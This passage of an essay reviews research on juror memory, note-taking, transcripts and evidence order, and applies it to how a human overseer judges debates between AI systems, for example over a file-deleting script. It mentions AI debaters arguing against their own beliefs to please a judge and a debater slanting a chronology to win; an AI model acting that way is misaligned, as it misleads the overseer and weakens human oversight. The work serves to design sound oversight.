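There is little evidence on how much people would use any of these tools. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on what happens when learners control transient information themselves, and they list play controls and rewatching among the topics still to study. There is more evidence that taking notes helps. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Burnett and Richmond in which younger and older adults both remembered more about medical conditions when they could take notes. People can come to depend on such records and remember less once they lose them, but unlike a student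 in an exam, an overseer can keep the transcript until she has decided.

The written debates give some reason to doubt that people will make full use of the options they have. In a quarter of the wrong decisions that Michael and colleagues reviewed, the overseer had ended the debate after one round. Listeners also need to notice that they missed something before they will replay it, and they may not. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who read what a single AI consultant wrote became more confident without becoming more accurate.

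The convenience of listening also makes checking harder. Participants in the podcast experiment liked that they could listen while driving or cooking, but complained that they couldn't verify the sources. For learning about a topic, 24% preferred podcasts alone, 19% preferred search results alone, and 58% wanted both. A company could follow that preference by playing the debate aloud and requiring the overseer to open the transcript at the disputed exchange before she decides.

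## What listeners remember of a long case

How much a listener seems to remember depends heavily on whether researchers test free recall, where people write down all they can without prompts, or recognition, where they mark statements true or false. The overseer of the file-deleting script needs free recall if she has to think of the decoding argument herself while weighing the case, but only recognition if somebody asks her whether the second system mentioned decoding.

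In *The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval* (2016), Thorley, Baxter and Lorek gave both tests to 130 people, nearly all students, who had just watched a 30-minute video of an American murder trial. The prosecution said Daniel Bias had shot his wife. Bias said she was threatening to kill herself and the gun went off when he tried to take it from her. The researchers counted 210 separate details in the evidence and the lawyers' arguments.

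One group of 26 people took no notes. Two groups took notes on blank paper, and two used a trial-ordered notebook, which has a labelled section for each witness and speech, in the order of the trial. Before the tests, the researchers took the notes away from one of the blank-paper groups and one of the notebook groups.

| Group | Details freely recalled | True statements recognised | How much people thought they remembered |
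|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 7% | 78% | 67% |
| Blank paper, notes taken away | 11% | 79% | 70% |
| Blank paper, notes kept | 12% | 78% | 68% |
| Notebook, taken away | 12% | 80% | 67% |
| Notebook, kept | 18% | 79% | 72% |

People without notes wrote down about 15 of the 210 details but recognised 78% of the true statements. Some of that was luck, since they also accepted 24% of the false statements. Overall, they judged about 77% of the statements correctly, where guessing would score 50%. If people guess whenever they don't know, a score of 77% means they knew about 54% of the answers, which is more than seven times the share of details they recalled unprompted.

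Recognition tests overstate how much people can recall unprompted, because the statement supplies most of the answer. One of the true statements was that the gun was a .357 Magnum, and in the false version it was a .357 Colt. Someone might pick the right one without ever having thought to mention the gun's make. An overseer has no list of the points that matter, so a high recognition score is weak evidence that the right argument will come to mind when she decides.

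Free recall has the opposite fault, because people leave out details that seem trivial, and many of the 210 details were trivial. Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues used the same trial in *The impact of individual differences on jurors' note taking during trials* (2019), but also scored the evidence by importance. They first had 33 people list the evidence most likely to influence a juror, which produced 16 items, half suggesting guilt and half innocence. One was that the victim was right-handed but had a wound on the left side of her head.

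In the first experiment, 141 people recalled an average of 6.3 of the 16 most important items, or 39%, although each wrote down only about 19 correct details in total. People remember important evidence much better than the rest. But these participants still left out more than half of the most important items, even though most of them had taken notes and the trial lasted only half an hour.

Jurors can forget decisive evidence. Lorek and colleagues describe an experiment by Costabile and Klein in which just over a fifth of mock jurors forgot that a wiretap had recorded the defendant confessing to the murder. Those who forgot were less likely to convict him. The jurors had read a summary of the case, so even readers can forget such important evidence.

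Lorek and colleagues found a similar link in their own data. The odds of a guilty verdict were about twice as high for each extra incriminating item a person recalled, and about half as high for each extra item suggesting innocence. It's unclear which caused which, because people gave their verdicts before the memory test and may have found it easier to recall evidence that supported their decision.

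### How well people judge their own memory

On average, the people Thorley and colleagues tested believed they could remember 69% of the trial, but none of the groups freely recalled more than 18%. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who say they remember 69% of a trial may mean they could follow a conversation about it, and the recognition scores suggest they could.

People who had kept their notebooks recalled two and a half times as much as people without notes, yet the two groups gave nearly the same estimate of their own memory. *Assisting Jurors* (Hope, Eales and Mirashi, 2014) also found that note-taking affected how well people recalled a trial but made no significant difference to how well they thought they could recall it. So a company would learn very little by asking an overseer whether she remembers enough of a debate to decide it.

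Between 88% and 95% of the details that each group recalled in writing were correct, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. An overseer's account of a debate may therefore be accurate but omit the exchange that should have settled the question, and checking the account for errors wouldn't reveal the omission.

### What people gain by taking notes

In *Effects of Notetaking on Verdicts and Evidence Processing in a Civil Trial*, ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1994) played 192 people a two-hour audiotape of a lawsuit against a chemical company. This experiment is the closest to the situation of an overseer who only listens. The four plaintiffs' injuries differed in severity, and the evidence supported some of their claims more strongly than others. Two hours of speech is about 18,000 words, nearly twice the length of the long explanation considered earlier.

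People who took notes recalled significantly more of the evidence relevant to the claims. They also distinguished correctly between the plaintiffs when assigning liability and compensation. The second result matters more for oversight because taking notes improved a decision that had a right answer, after a long case that people could only hear.

Other experiments also found that taking notes helps people remember a case. In *Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall* (1994), Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson showed 144 students a 75-minute video about a complicated fraud and let half of them take notes. The note-takers, who could consult their notes, did better on a test that included eleven open-ended questions. Those with longer, more accurate or better organised notes also recalled the case more accurately, though attentive people would probably both take better notes and remember more. The Scottish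 Government review also describes an experiment by Fitzgerald, using a two-hour trial, in which notes helped people aged 55 to 75 as well as college students.

The gains from note-taking are large relative to how much people differ from one another. In Lorek and colleagues' first experiment, note-takers recalled an average of 20.1 correct details, compared with 14.6 for people without notes. The difference was d = 0.71 (d, like g, is measured in standard deviations), which means the average note-taker recalled more than about 76% of the people without notes did. In the experiment by Thorley and colleagues, d was between 1.0 and 1.1 for three of the four note-taking groups. For the fourth group, who kept their notebooks, the paper gives 2.42, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 1.4.

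These figures come mainly from young people at one English university. Participants were grouped by the day they attended, which is weaker than random assignment. The gains are also small, at five or six extra details from half an hour of evidence, and even the best group left out 82% of the details.

Notes did not affect the verdict in either of these experiments. That isn't strong evidence against notes, because the Bias trial tends to divide people and the researchers had no correct verdict to score against. But notes don't seem to help people understand difficult material. In a study by Dann and colleagues, described in the Scottish Government review, 480 people watched a 70-minute trial that depended on DNA evidence, and taking notes did not improve their understanding of the science. Similarly, an overseer could write down word for word that the script decodes names after checking them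 and still not understand why that matters.

An overseer in a consultancy takes part in a conversation, so she has to speak as well as write. Notes seem to help there too. In research led by the psychologist Sarah Brown-Schmidt, people who took notes on a conversation retained more of it than their partners did, though not necessarily more accurately, according to Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023).

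### Writing notes and keeping them

Taking notes may help a listener pay closer attention and organise the material while she listens, and keeping the notes lets her look up what she has forgotten. To tell these effects apart, researchers take some people's notes away before the memory test.

In *The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking*, Horowitz and Bordens (2002) tested what jurors remembered, without their notes, from a videotaped civil trial of about an hour. The paper's abstract gives 567 participants and the Scottish Government review gives 576, but only 576 divides into juries of six and twelve. Jurors who had taken notes recalled significantly more relevant facts. However, the researchers collected the notes only after the juries had reached their verdicts. While deliberating, jurors had been free to reread their notes and hear what others had written, and either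 could explain their better recall.

ForsterLee and colleagues avoided this problem by having one group of note-takers decide without their notes. This group performed almost identically to the group that kept them, and the researchers concluded that the benefit came from writing the notes. The Scottish Government review highlights another result from the same data: only the people who kept their notes recalled significantly more facts than people who took none. Both results can be true, because when two groups of note-takers score almost the same, one group's advantage over people without notes can be just large enough to be statistically significant while the other's falls just short.

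Later experiments with blank paper mostly agree with ForsterLee and colleagues. In the experiment by Thorley and colleagues, people recalled 11% of the details without their notes and 12% with them. Lorek and colleagues found averages of 19.5 details without notes and 20.7 with them. That difference (d = 0.15) was not significant, but they did not record whether people looked at their notes. The Scottish Government review cites one exception, an experiment by Kelly with 120 people and a 44-minute trial, in which keeping notes helped.

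So writing notes helps even if the listener never sees them again, and keeping ordinary notes adds little when the test comes straight after a half-hour video. An overseer still has reason to keep hers. People in a free recall test are scored on how much they can remember, while an overseer often needs to check one particular thing, such as which system first mentioned backups. She will also forget more over a long explanation than people forget in half an hour.

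In Thorley's (2016) *Note Taking and Note Reviewing Enhance Jurors' Recall of Trial Information*, taking notes improved people's recall of a trial, and time set aside for rereading the notes improved it further. Thorley showed a trial video to 144 people, three quarters of whom took notes. For ten minutes afterwards, a third of the note-takers reread their notes, a third went over the trial in their heads, and a third did an unrelated task that prevented both, as did the people who had taken no notes. People who merely have their notes beside them may not study them much, which would explain why keeping notes made so little difference in the other experiments.

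It is less clear why writing helps. Thorley and colleagues suggest that note-takers connect and group ideas as they write, which makes the ideas easier to recall later, but they point out that many students copy lectures word for word without doing this. Speech is faster than handwriting, so people who try to copy it will fall behind. Lorek and colleagues found that faster writers noted more of the 16 important items, and that people who noted more of them later recalled more.

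### Notebooks with headings

Many jurors don't know how to take notes during a trial. Some jurors in English courts told researchers they "had a problem knowing what to write down", and others found it hard to keep up with the evidence. The Scottish Government review also reports that one juror in New South Wales filled 17 exercise books and wanted to go through all of them in the jury room.

Hope and colleagues designed the trial-ordered notebook to help with this. It had two pages for each part of the trial, including separate sections for what each witness said to the side that called them and under cross-examination. They tested it on 58 people, who watched a 35-minute trial and then answered specific questions about it, such as when the suspect had left his girlfriend's house. This task, called cued recall, is easier than free recall but harder than recognition. People with the notebook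 did significantly better than people with blank paper, who did only slightly better than people with no notes.

The groups in that study averaged fewer than 20 people, so the result needed repeating. Thorley and colleagues used a slightly adapted notebook and again found an advantage. Notebook users wrote down 26% of the trial's details, compared with 15% for people using blank paper. Their notes were also slightly more accurate, with 97% of what they wrote correct, compared with 94%.

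But the advantage in recall disappeared when people no longer had their notes. Notebook users then recalled 12% of the details and blank-paper users 11%. The headings helped people record more of the trial and find it again, but apparently didn't help them remember it, so the benefit depends on having the notebook when deciding.

A notebook for an AI debate would be easy to design if the debaters speak in a fixed order. It could have a section for each turn and perhaps a column for the other side's reply. Headings by topic would be harder to choose, since nobody knows beforehand which issue, such as the order of checking and decoding, will decide the debate.

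Regular overseers might also improve with practice. In *The impact of prior trial experience on mock jurors' note taking*, 60 people took notes on two different trials in separate sessions. They wrote down more correct and important evidence the second time but did not recall significantly more of it. They took the memory tests without their notes, so the experiment could not show whether better notes help people who can consult them.

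### When note-taking made no difference in real trials

The main evidence against note-taking comes from Heuer and Penrod's experiment in Wisconsin courtrooms. Jurors who took notes did no better on multiple-choice tests of memory and understanding than jurors who did not. The Scottish Government review suggests this may be because jurors answered the questionnaire after about two days and without their notes.

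The form of the test probably contributed as well. A multiple-choice question shows the right answer among the options, so it is closer to recognition than to free recall. Thorley and colleagues found that notes made no difference to recognition, even minutes after the trial and even for people who still had them. This explanation is uncertain, though, because juries that took notes in *The effects of note-taking and trial transcript access on mock jury decisions* (Horowitz and ForsterLee, 2001) appeared better at recognising relevant evidence and at rejecting false statements about it.

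The delay does not fully explain the Wisconsin result either. If writing notes strengthens memory by itself, some of the benefit should have remained after two days. The result suggests that any such benefit is too small or too short-lived to show up on such a test. That matters little to an overseer who decides straight after a debate with her notes in front of her, but it would matter if she had to explain her decision later in the week.

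Heuer and Penrod ran a second field experiment, covering 160 trials in 33 American states, and had jurors complete the questionnaire before leaving the courtroom. Note-takers again showed no advantage. But this time the jurors only rated how well they thought they remembered the evidence, and in the laboratory such ratings stay the same even when notes have clearly improved memory. The experiment also gave some evidence that people keep taking notes as a case goes on, since jurors wrote proportionally more about the defence, which comes last.

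In a New Zealand study that the Scottish Government review describes, 94% of 234 real jurors who took notes said the notes were a useful memory aid. The recorded deliberations in Dann and colleagues' mock trials are better evidence because they show how jurors used their notes. Jurors referred to them in three quarters of the juries that had them, and only one reference was wrong, about a witness's last name. But two jurors in New South Wales, from separate trials, complained that inconsistencies between people's notes had caused disagreement.

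### Why a full transcript helped less than expected

In Horowitz and ForsterLee's one-hour trial, which had four plaintiffs and a correct set of awards, some juries took notes and some received a transcript to use during deliberation and in the memory test. The transcript did not help more than notes did, even though a transcript contains everything that an overseer's notes might miss.

People with the transcript recalled more than people without it, but no more than people who had taken notes. They also had the text in front of them during the memory test, so it partly measured how well they could look things up. More importantly, the transcript did not help juries reach the correct awards. Juries that took notes distinguished stronger claims from weaker ones and awarded less money overall than juries without notes, which did not make that distinction.

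Horowitz and ForsterLee suspected that the transcript was too long to navigate, and a rough calculation supports this. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, which would take the average adult 38 minutes to read, and the juries had at most 30 minutes to deliberate. Notes are much shorter, and the person who wrote them has already chosen what seemed important and knows roughly where to find it.

In an experiment with 92 psychology students and a 55-minute trial, Kelly gave one group a transcript, another a shorter package (a chronology of events, written legal instructions and a flowchart for reaching a verdict), and a third both. According to the Scottish Government review, the groups with the package remembered significantly more facts than the group with only the transcript. The chronology is the most likely reason, since the other documents deal with the law, but the experiment didn't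 test it separately.

Somebody has to choose what goes into a chronology. If one of the debating systems wrote it, the choice of entries would become another way to argue, and the overseer might not notice an omission. The two systems could be required to agree on each entry, or a person could prepare the chronology from the transcript, though this would use some of the human time that debate is supposed to save.

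Transcripts may be more useful when the material is technical. In *Effects of Technicality and Access to Trial Transcripts on Verdicts* (Bourgeois, Horowitz and ForsterLee, 1993), 48 adults heard either a more technical or a less technical version of a medical malpractice case, with or without access to a verbatim transcript while they decided. The evidence favoured the defendant. The researchers expected people who couldn't follow it to rely on the simpler thought that the harm need not have happened, and to side with the plaintiff.

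People who heard the less technical version tended to decide for the defendant, who had the better evidence. Among those who heard the more technical version, people with access to the transcript were more likely to decide that way. The results are tentative because each condition had only about a dozen people. This is the one transcript study that varied how technical the evidence was, but the Scottish Government review omits it and counts only two studies of full transcripts. Debates about code will usually be closer to the more technical version.

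### Whether search changes this

A searchable transcript avoids the problem that Horowitz and ForsterLee suspected, whatever its length, so the results for paper transcripts probably underestimate how useful electronic ones can be. The Scottish Government review mentions a searchable version as a possible remedy but found no experiment that had tested one.

The closest evidence comes from Melbourne, where researchers recruited 152 people from a criminal court's jury pool and showed them a 60-minute terrorism trial. The juries received pictures of the prosecution's exhibits and part of the transcript, on tablets or in ring binders. Juries with tablets found material easily and finished deliberating sooner than juries with binders, who spent longer turning pages. The preliminary results did not cover memory, comprehension or the quality of the juries' decisions.

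In an earlier pilot by some of the same researchers, juries with tablets were significantly more likely to convict. The researchers thought this might be because only the prosecution had presented visual evidence. A tool that makes documents easier to consult could likewise favour an AI system that supplies more documents than its opponent, regardless of which is right.

Search also depends on recall, because an overseer has to think of a word before she can type it. People who can recognise most of a trial's details can recall only a small share of them unprompted. If she has forgotten the remark about decoding, she has no reason to search for it. She might still recognise its importance if she saw it in her notes or in a one-page list of the points on which the two systems disagreed.

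## Whether the first or the last argument has more influence

The order of a debate can affect both what an overseer remembers and what she decides. She may remember the last speaker best and still side with the first, because the opening shaped how she understood everything after it. A primacy effect means that whatever came first has more influence, and a recency effect means that whatever came last does. In the debate about the file-deleting script, the system that called the script safe spoke first and its opponent spoke last, so primacy would push the overseer towards running the script and recency towards blocking it.

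In 1959, the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that the outcome can depend on timing. They edited the transcripts of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that everything for the plaintiff formed one long block and everything for the defendant another. They then varied the delays, with the results that LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, part of an open textbook, describes:

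| Timing | Effect on judgment |
|---|---|
| Both sides together, then an immediate judgment | None |
| Both sides together, then a judgment a week later | Primacy |
| One side, a week's wait, the other side, then an immediate judgment | Recency |

Memory explains the recency effect fairly well. When a week separated the two sides, people remembered much more about the side they had just heard. The primacy effect is harder to explain. Perhaps people who judged a week later had forgotten both sides about equally, so the second side had lost the advantage of being fresh, while the first kept any advantage from shaping their impressions. For people who judged at once, the two advantages may have cancelled out.

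A twenty-minute debate followed by an immediate decision is most like the timing that produced no order effect. If a company plays one system's case this week and the other's next week, the later case will probably have more influence. If the overseer hears both cases in one sitting and decides a week later, the earlier case may have more influence.

### How each new argument changes a belief

Recency can also occur when nobody has forgotten anything. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, in which a person moves her belief up or down after each piece of evidence and starts from the new belief when the next piece arrives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the formula as

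Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ × (s(eₖ) − R).

Cₖ is how strongly she believes a claim after the k-th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of that evidence is s(eₖ), and R is the standard she measures it against. When she is judging whether a single claim is true, Hogarth and Einhorn set R to 0 and let strength range from −1 (strongly against the claim) to +1 (strongly in favour).

The weight wₖ depends on Cₖ₋₁, her belief in the claim before she hears the new evidence. It equals Cₖ₋₁ for evidence against the claim and 1 − Cₖ₋₁ for evidence in favour, so if she is nearly certain the claim is true, evidence against it can lower her belief much more than evidence in favour can raise it. The full model also multiplies the weight by her sensitivity to evidence, which is 1 (full sensitivity) in the examples here.

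Suppose an overseer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the script is safe and hears an argument in favour with a strength of +0.5. Her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.75. An equally strong argument against the script then lowers it by 0.75 × 0.5, to 0.375. In the opposite order, her belief falls to 0.25 and then rises by 0.75 × 0.5, to 0.625. Whether she ends up trusting or doubting the script therefore depends on which argument she hears last.

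Under these assumptions, reversing the order of two opposing arguments changes her final belief by the product of their strengths, whatever she believed at the start. The change is 0.25 if both arguments have strength 0.5, but only 0.01 if both have strength 0.1. Order should therefore matter most when both sides have a strong case. It makes no difference when both arguments support the same side.

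Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the same predictions, with strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency for conflicting evidence, as the model predicts, and the effect was stronger when the conflicting pieces were further apart in value. It was still significant among people who had been trained to help them understand the task, so clear instructions may not be enough to protect an overseer.

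The formula also suggests that short, alternating turns are better than long speeches. Suppose each side has three arguments of strength 0.5. If one side presents all three before the other replies, the overseer finishes at 0.12 or 0.88, depending on which side went first. If the sides alternate, she finishes at 0.34 or 0.66, so the last speaker's advantage is less than half as large.

So far, the overseer has updated her belief after every argument. If she judges only once, at the end, she may combine the arguments differently. According to *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025), Hogarth and Einhorn expected that in short, simple tasks, the last argument would have more influence (recency) when people judge step by step, and the first would have more (primacy) when they judge once. For complex tasks such as legal cases, they expected recency either way, because keeping all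 the evidence in mind for one final judgment is so demanding that people update as they go, even if nobody asks them to.

Another explanation of recency is that people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs each time they update. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* applies this idea to a task in which people see a series of coloured beads and estimate which hidden box they came from. If someone keeps only 90% of the weight of their earlier belief at each update, the first of eight beads counts about 48% as much as the last. Overrating or underrating each new bead would not by itself produce an order effect.

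In both explanations, a person takes evidence at face value. In a debate, she also knows that each speaker wants to win. Barnett and colleagues studied this situation with a game in which two contestants could see five sticks and a judge had to decide whether their average length was more than five inches. One contestant earned money if the judge decided it was longer, and the other if the judge decided it was shorter. Each contestant showed the judge one stick. When the two sticks were equally strong evidence for opposite sides, the 723 participants tended to give more weight to the second stick.

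About two thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When the first stick these people saw was weak, such as a six-inch one from the contestant arguing for "longer", their belief in that contestant's side fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. They seem to have reasoned that a contestant with a longer stick would have shown it. Setting R above 0 in the belief-adjustment model can allow for this, because evidence then has to meet a minimum standard, but a model of a listener who reasons about the speaker's motives fitted the results better. An AI debater that speaks first and opens with a weak point could therefore reduce listeners' belief in its own side.

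### Mock trials with the two sides reversed

Legal systems differ on who speaks last. In American federal criminal trials, the prosecution makes a closing argument, the defence responds, and the prosecution may then reply. German law gives the last word to the defendant.

*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) tested whether the order of the evidence could affect the verdict in a case about money stolen from a company safe. An eyewitness, the type of car at the scene and the small number of people with the access code all pointed to an employee. But someone had seen him soon after the theft in a place that was hard to reach in that time. Participants read the evidence on a screen and could not return to earlier items, so in that respect they were more like listeners than readers of a full transcript.

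In the first experiment, with 221 people, those who read the incriminating evidence first thought the employee less likely to be guilty than those who read the two sides' evidence in a mixed order. The difference in verdicts was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 332 people, added a group who read the evidence in the employee's favour first. About half of the participants also had to state, halfway through, which way they were leaning. Their answers were as follows:

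| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Incriminating last | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

The people most inclined to convict at the halfway point were the least likely to convict at the end. Stating a leaning at that point did not change the order effect. Among people who gave only a final judgment, the paper's figures imply that about 28% convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and 55% when it came last.

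Order probably affected accuracy too. The researchers designed the case so that, by their calculation, the evidence made guilt more than 99.9% likely. By that standard, more people reached the wrong verdict when the defence's evidence came last.

Qiao and Lagnado found that the side presented last had more influence only when people judged the evidence piece by piece. They gave 159 people a written case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Each side had four pieces of evidence. People who gave a rating after every piece put the final probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts also depended on the order. People who judged only after each set of four pieces showed no significant order effect.

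Each step-by-step rating roughly matched what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would give from the person's previous rating and the strength she assigned to the new evidence. If those strengths stayed the same, Bayes' rule would give the same final answer in any order. So order affected the final ratings either because people judged the same evidence differently depending on when they saw it, or because small errors added up over eight ratings.

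In a second experiment, 93 people rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and then saw all of the other side's evidence at once. Their average estimate of guilt was 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, but the difference was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado concluded that recency comes from judging the latest evidence one piece at a time. But the experiment was small, and its results are compatible with a recency effect of up to about 15 points.

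Engel and colleagues' results also suggest that recency doesn't depend entirely on repeated ratings. They describe an earlier experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson in which people who rated guilt after each piece of evidence always showed recency, while those who judged once showed it only if they had also received background information. Asking for repeated ratings still seems to make recency more likely.

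Most other studies of mock jurors also found a recency effect. Costabile and Klein found that jurors convicted more often when the last witness gave a critical piece of incriminating evidence than when the first witness did. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports more guilty verdicts when the last piece of evidence was strong than when it was weak, and no primacy effect.

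Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from giving more weight to what they hear last. Qiao and Lagnado list Enescu and Kuhn's study of Swiss criminal judges among those that found this recency effect. In Maegherman and colleagues' study of 407 law students, later evidence had more effect on how likely the students thought guilt was, but order did not change how often they convicted. The order of arguments may therefore change a listener's confidence without changing her decision, especially if she was already leaning strongly one way.

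The main exception is an experiment in Pennington's *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982). He argued that earlier studies had not reproduced how a criminal trial works, so he kept the trial's structure and changed the order of witnesses and testimony within it. Mock jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the strongest incriminating witnesses, and the strongest parts of their testimony, came first. This result is more relevant to which argument a debater should lead with than to which debater should speak first. It fits the stick game, in which a weak opening damaged the contestant's own case.

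Wells and colleagues, whose experiment Engel and colleagues describe, also found that the defence did better if it gave its opening statement early in the trial. An opening statement tells jurors what to look for in the evidence that follows, while evidence that comes last can only change how they see what they have already heard. Primacy may therefore be more likely when the first speaker gets to explain what the dispute is about.

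### Evidence arranged as a story

In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors use the evidence to build an account of what happened and why, rather than adding it up piece by piece. They learn from the trial judge what each possible verdict requires, and then choose the verdict that best matches their story. They have more confidence in a story if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent, and has no good alternative.

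If jurors settle on a story only after hearing everything, which side goes first shouldn't matter much, but how easily they can turn each side's evidence into a story should. Pennington and Hastie tested the second prediction with a tape-recorded trial. They presented a side's evidence either in the order the events happened or in the order witnesses might testify, with parts of the same event scattered across witnesses. A side won more verdicts when its evidence came in the order of events.

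This experiment is particularly relevant to spoken debate because people had to build their stories from what they heard. An AI system arguing against the file-deleting script could describe what happens to one file name, which arrives encoded, passes the check, and sends the script outside the folder once decoded. If the same facts were spread over six exchanges, among points about permissions and backups, the overseer would have to put them in order herself. A clear story could help a false account as much as a true one, though an opponent can point out flaws in the story.

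Engel and colleagues found signs that people adjusted their view of the evidence to fit their verdict. Before the case, participants judged similar kinds of evidence in harmless settings. For example, they judged how well a confident eyewitness could show who had brought flowers for a colleague. They judged the evidence again after reaching a verdict. On average, their ratings moved 4% to 5% of the scale towards the side they had chosen.

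This process could favour either the first or the last speaker. A listener who settles on a story early may explain away what comes later. If she is still undecided near the end, she may give the latest evidence her full attention and let it determine which story she adopts. Engel and colleagues found just as much adjustment in every order, so this process doesn't by itself explain why the later evidence had more influence in their case.

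### Conflicting results from AI debates

Some AI debate experiments have found an advantage for the first argument and others for the last. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about 61% of the debates overall, even though the second speaker had the last word.

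Differences between the stories, rather than the speaking order, could explain this result. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every version of each story. The culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories where the accuser went first were easier, readers would have done better on them in either order. The two easiest of four stories would both be in that group by chance one time in six. The paper reports a very small p-value for the difference, but the test treated each reader as separate evidence and didn't account for there being only four stories.

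Liu and colleagues also report that a debater with a rhetorical advantage won 67% of the time when speaking first and 50% when speaking second. But the same speaker went first in every version of a story, whichever side had the advantage, so this difference is not independent evidence of a primacy effect. Testing each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the story.

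An AI judge favoured the second speaker in an experiment reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Four language models debated 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In one version, the second debater could read the first's argument before replying in the same round. In five of the six pairings between models, the second debater won far more than the 145 out of 290 debates expected if position made no difference.

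The second debater could answer every argument and had the last word, but may also have had the better side. In these debates, the first debater chose which position to defend after reading a description of the judge, which Carro and colleagues had written to conflict with the debater's own beliefs. Debaters often argued against their beliefs to please the judge, but the AI judge did not play the person described and had instructions to be objective.

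The second debater therefore often got the position that the first one believed. Models were generally more persuasive when defending what they believed, and the judge tended to choose the same position on a question whoever argued for it. Repeating the debate with the other model going first did not solve the problem, because that model might choose the same position for the same reason. The results don't show how much of the second debater's advantage came from speaking second.

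The mock jurors mostly showed recency, so people do not always favour the first speaker. AI systems do not always favour what comes last, either. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of otherwise neutral filler. Four language models changed their stated beliefs more when the evidence came first. This result may differ from the AI judge's because no opposing argument was involved.

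The chance to answer an opponent may explain some of the conflict. In a 1962 experiment by Insko, which Engel and colleagues describe, mock jurors heard statements that either dealt with the other side's evidence or ignored it. The second side had the advantage when only its statement dealt with that evidence, but the first side had the advantage when only its statement did so and the jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. Speaking second usually makes it easier to answer the other side, so an apparent recency effect may partly come from a good rebuttal.

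The second speaker had less chance to use that advantage in the detective debates. Speakers could not introduce new evidence in their final rebuttals. When the researchers rewrote one side's turns to give it a rhetorical advantage, they left the other side's turns unchanged, so the replies still answered the original wording. The first speaker also began by describing the crime to someone who had not read the story. If readers built their own account around that description, the story model would help explain why the first speaker did better.

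The effect of order may also depend on whether people can return to earlier evidence. Participants in Engel and colleagues' experiments could not, and the later evidence clearly influenced them more. The experiments had no comparison group that could look back, so they don't show whether this made a difference. Still, a listener who can't look back has more reason to rely on what she heard last.

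### Ways to reduce order effects

The simplest way to give both systems an equal chance to reply is to have them prepare each turn at the same time, without seeing the other's. The organisers can then choose which speech the overseer gets first. Carro and colleagues note that most earlier debate experiments used simultaneous turns, including those by Khan, Kenton, Michael and their colleagues.

Simultaneous turns work less well for a listener, because one recording still has to play before the other. They can also separate an argument from its answer. If the first speech of a round raises the decoding problem, the overseer hears the other side's independently prepared speech and then another from the first side before the reply. In the last round, both systems can make claims that nobody will answer. Letting each side give a short final reply with no new evidence would reduce that problem,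 but one side would still speak last.

Organisers can also swap the order, so that half of the overseers hear one side first and half hear the other. Suppose the honest side would win 60% of the time without any order effect, but 70% when it speaks last and 50% when it speaks first. With the order swapped for half of the overseers, it would still win 60% of the time on average. Swapping therefore prevents the order from systematically favouring either side, which matters if the decisions will be used to train the debating systems. It doesn't make any single overseer more accurate, but if the two groups reach different decisions about the same debate, the order may have affected the result.

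Simultaneous speeches are easy to swap within a round. In a debate with live replies, swapping the recordings would put answers before the arguments they address, so the systems would have to debate again with the other one opening. Each system should defend the same position in both debates. If the opening system could choose its position each time, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, a change in the result might not be due to order.

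The evidence doesn't show that a pause before deciding removes order effects. In Miller and Campbell's experiment, people showed no order effect when they judged immediately after hearing both sides, but a primacy effect when they waited a week. A ten-minute break might work differently, particularly if the overseer used it to reread her notes on the first half of the debate. Avoiding a long gap between the two sides would be safer, because such a gap produced a recency effect in the same experiment.

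Asking for a single final judgment takes no extra effort and may help. Qiao and Lagnado's results support this, and *The cost of asking* reports four experiments, with 868 people in all, in which giving one evaluation biased later ones. But people in Engel and colleagues' experiments showed recency even when they judged only once, so a single judgment will not reliably remove it. Researchers who want to track how opinions change during a debate could collect running ratings from a separate group of listeners and ask the overseers to judge only at the end.

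## Understanding the rules for judging when they are spoken or written

An overseer has to understand the rule for deciding a debate as well as the arguments in it. In the debate about the file-deleting script, her rule is that a system loses if its opponent exposes any of its claims as misleading. Jurors receive much longer rules, mostly spoken, and often misunderstand them. In *Jury Instructions*, Steele and Thornburg tested standard American instructions and found that jurors understood less than half of the content.

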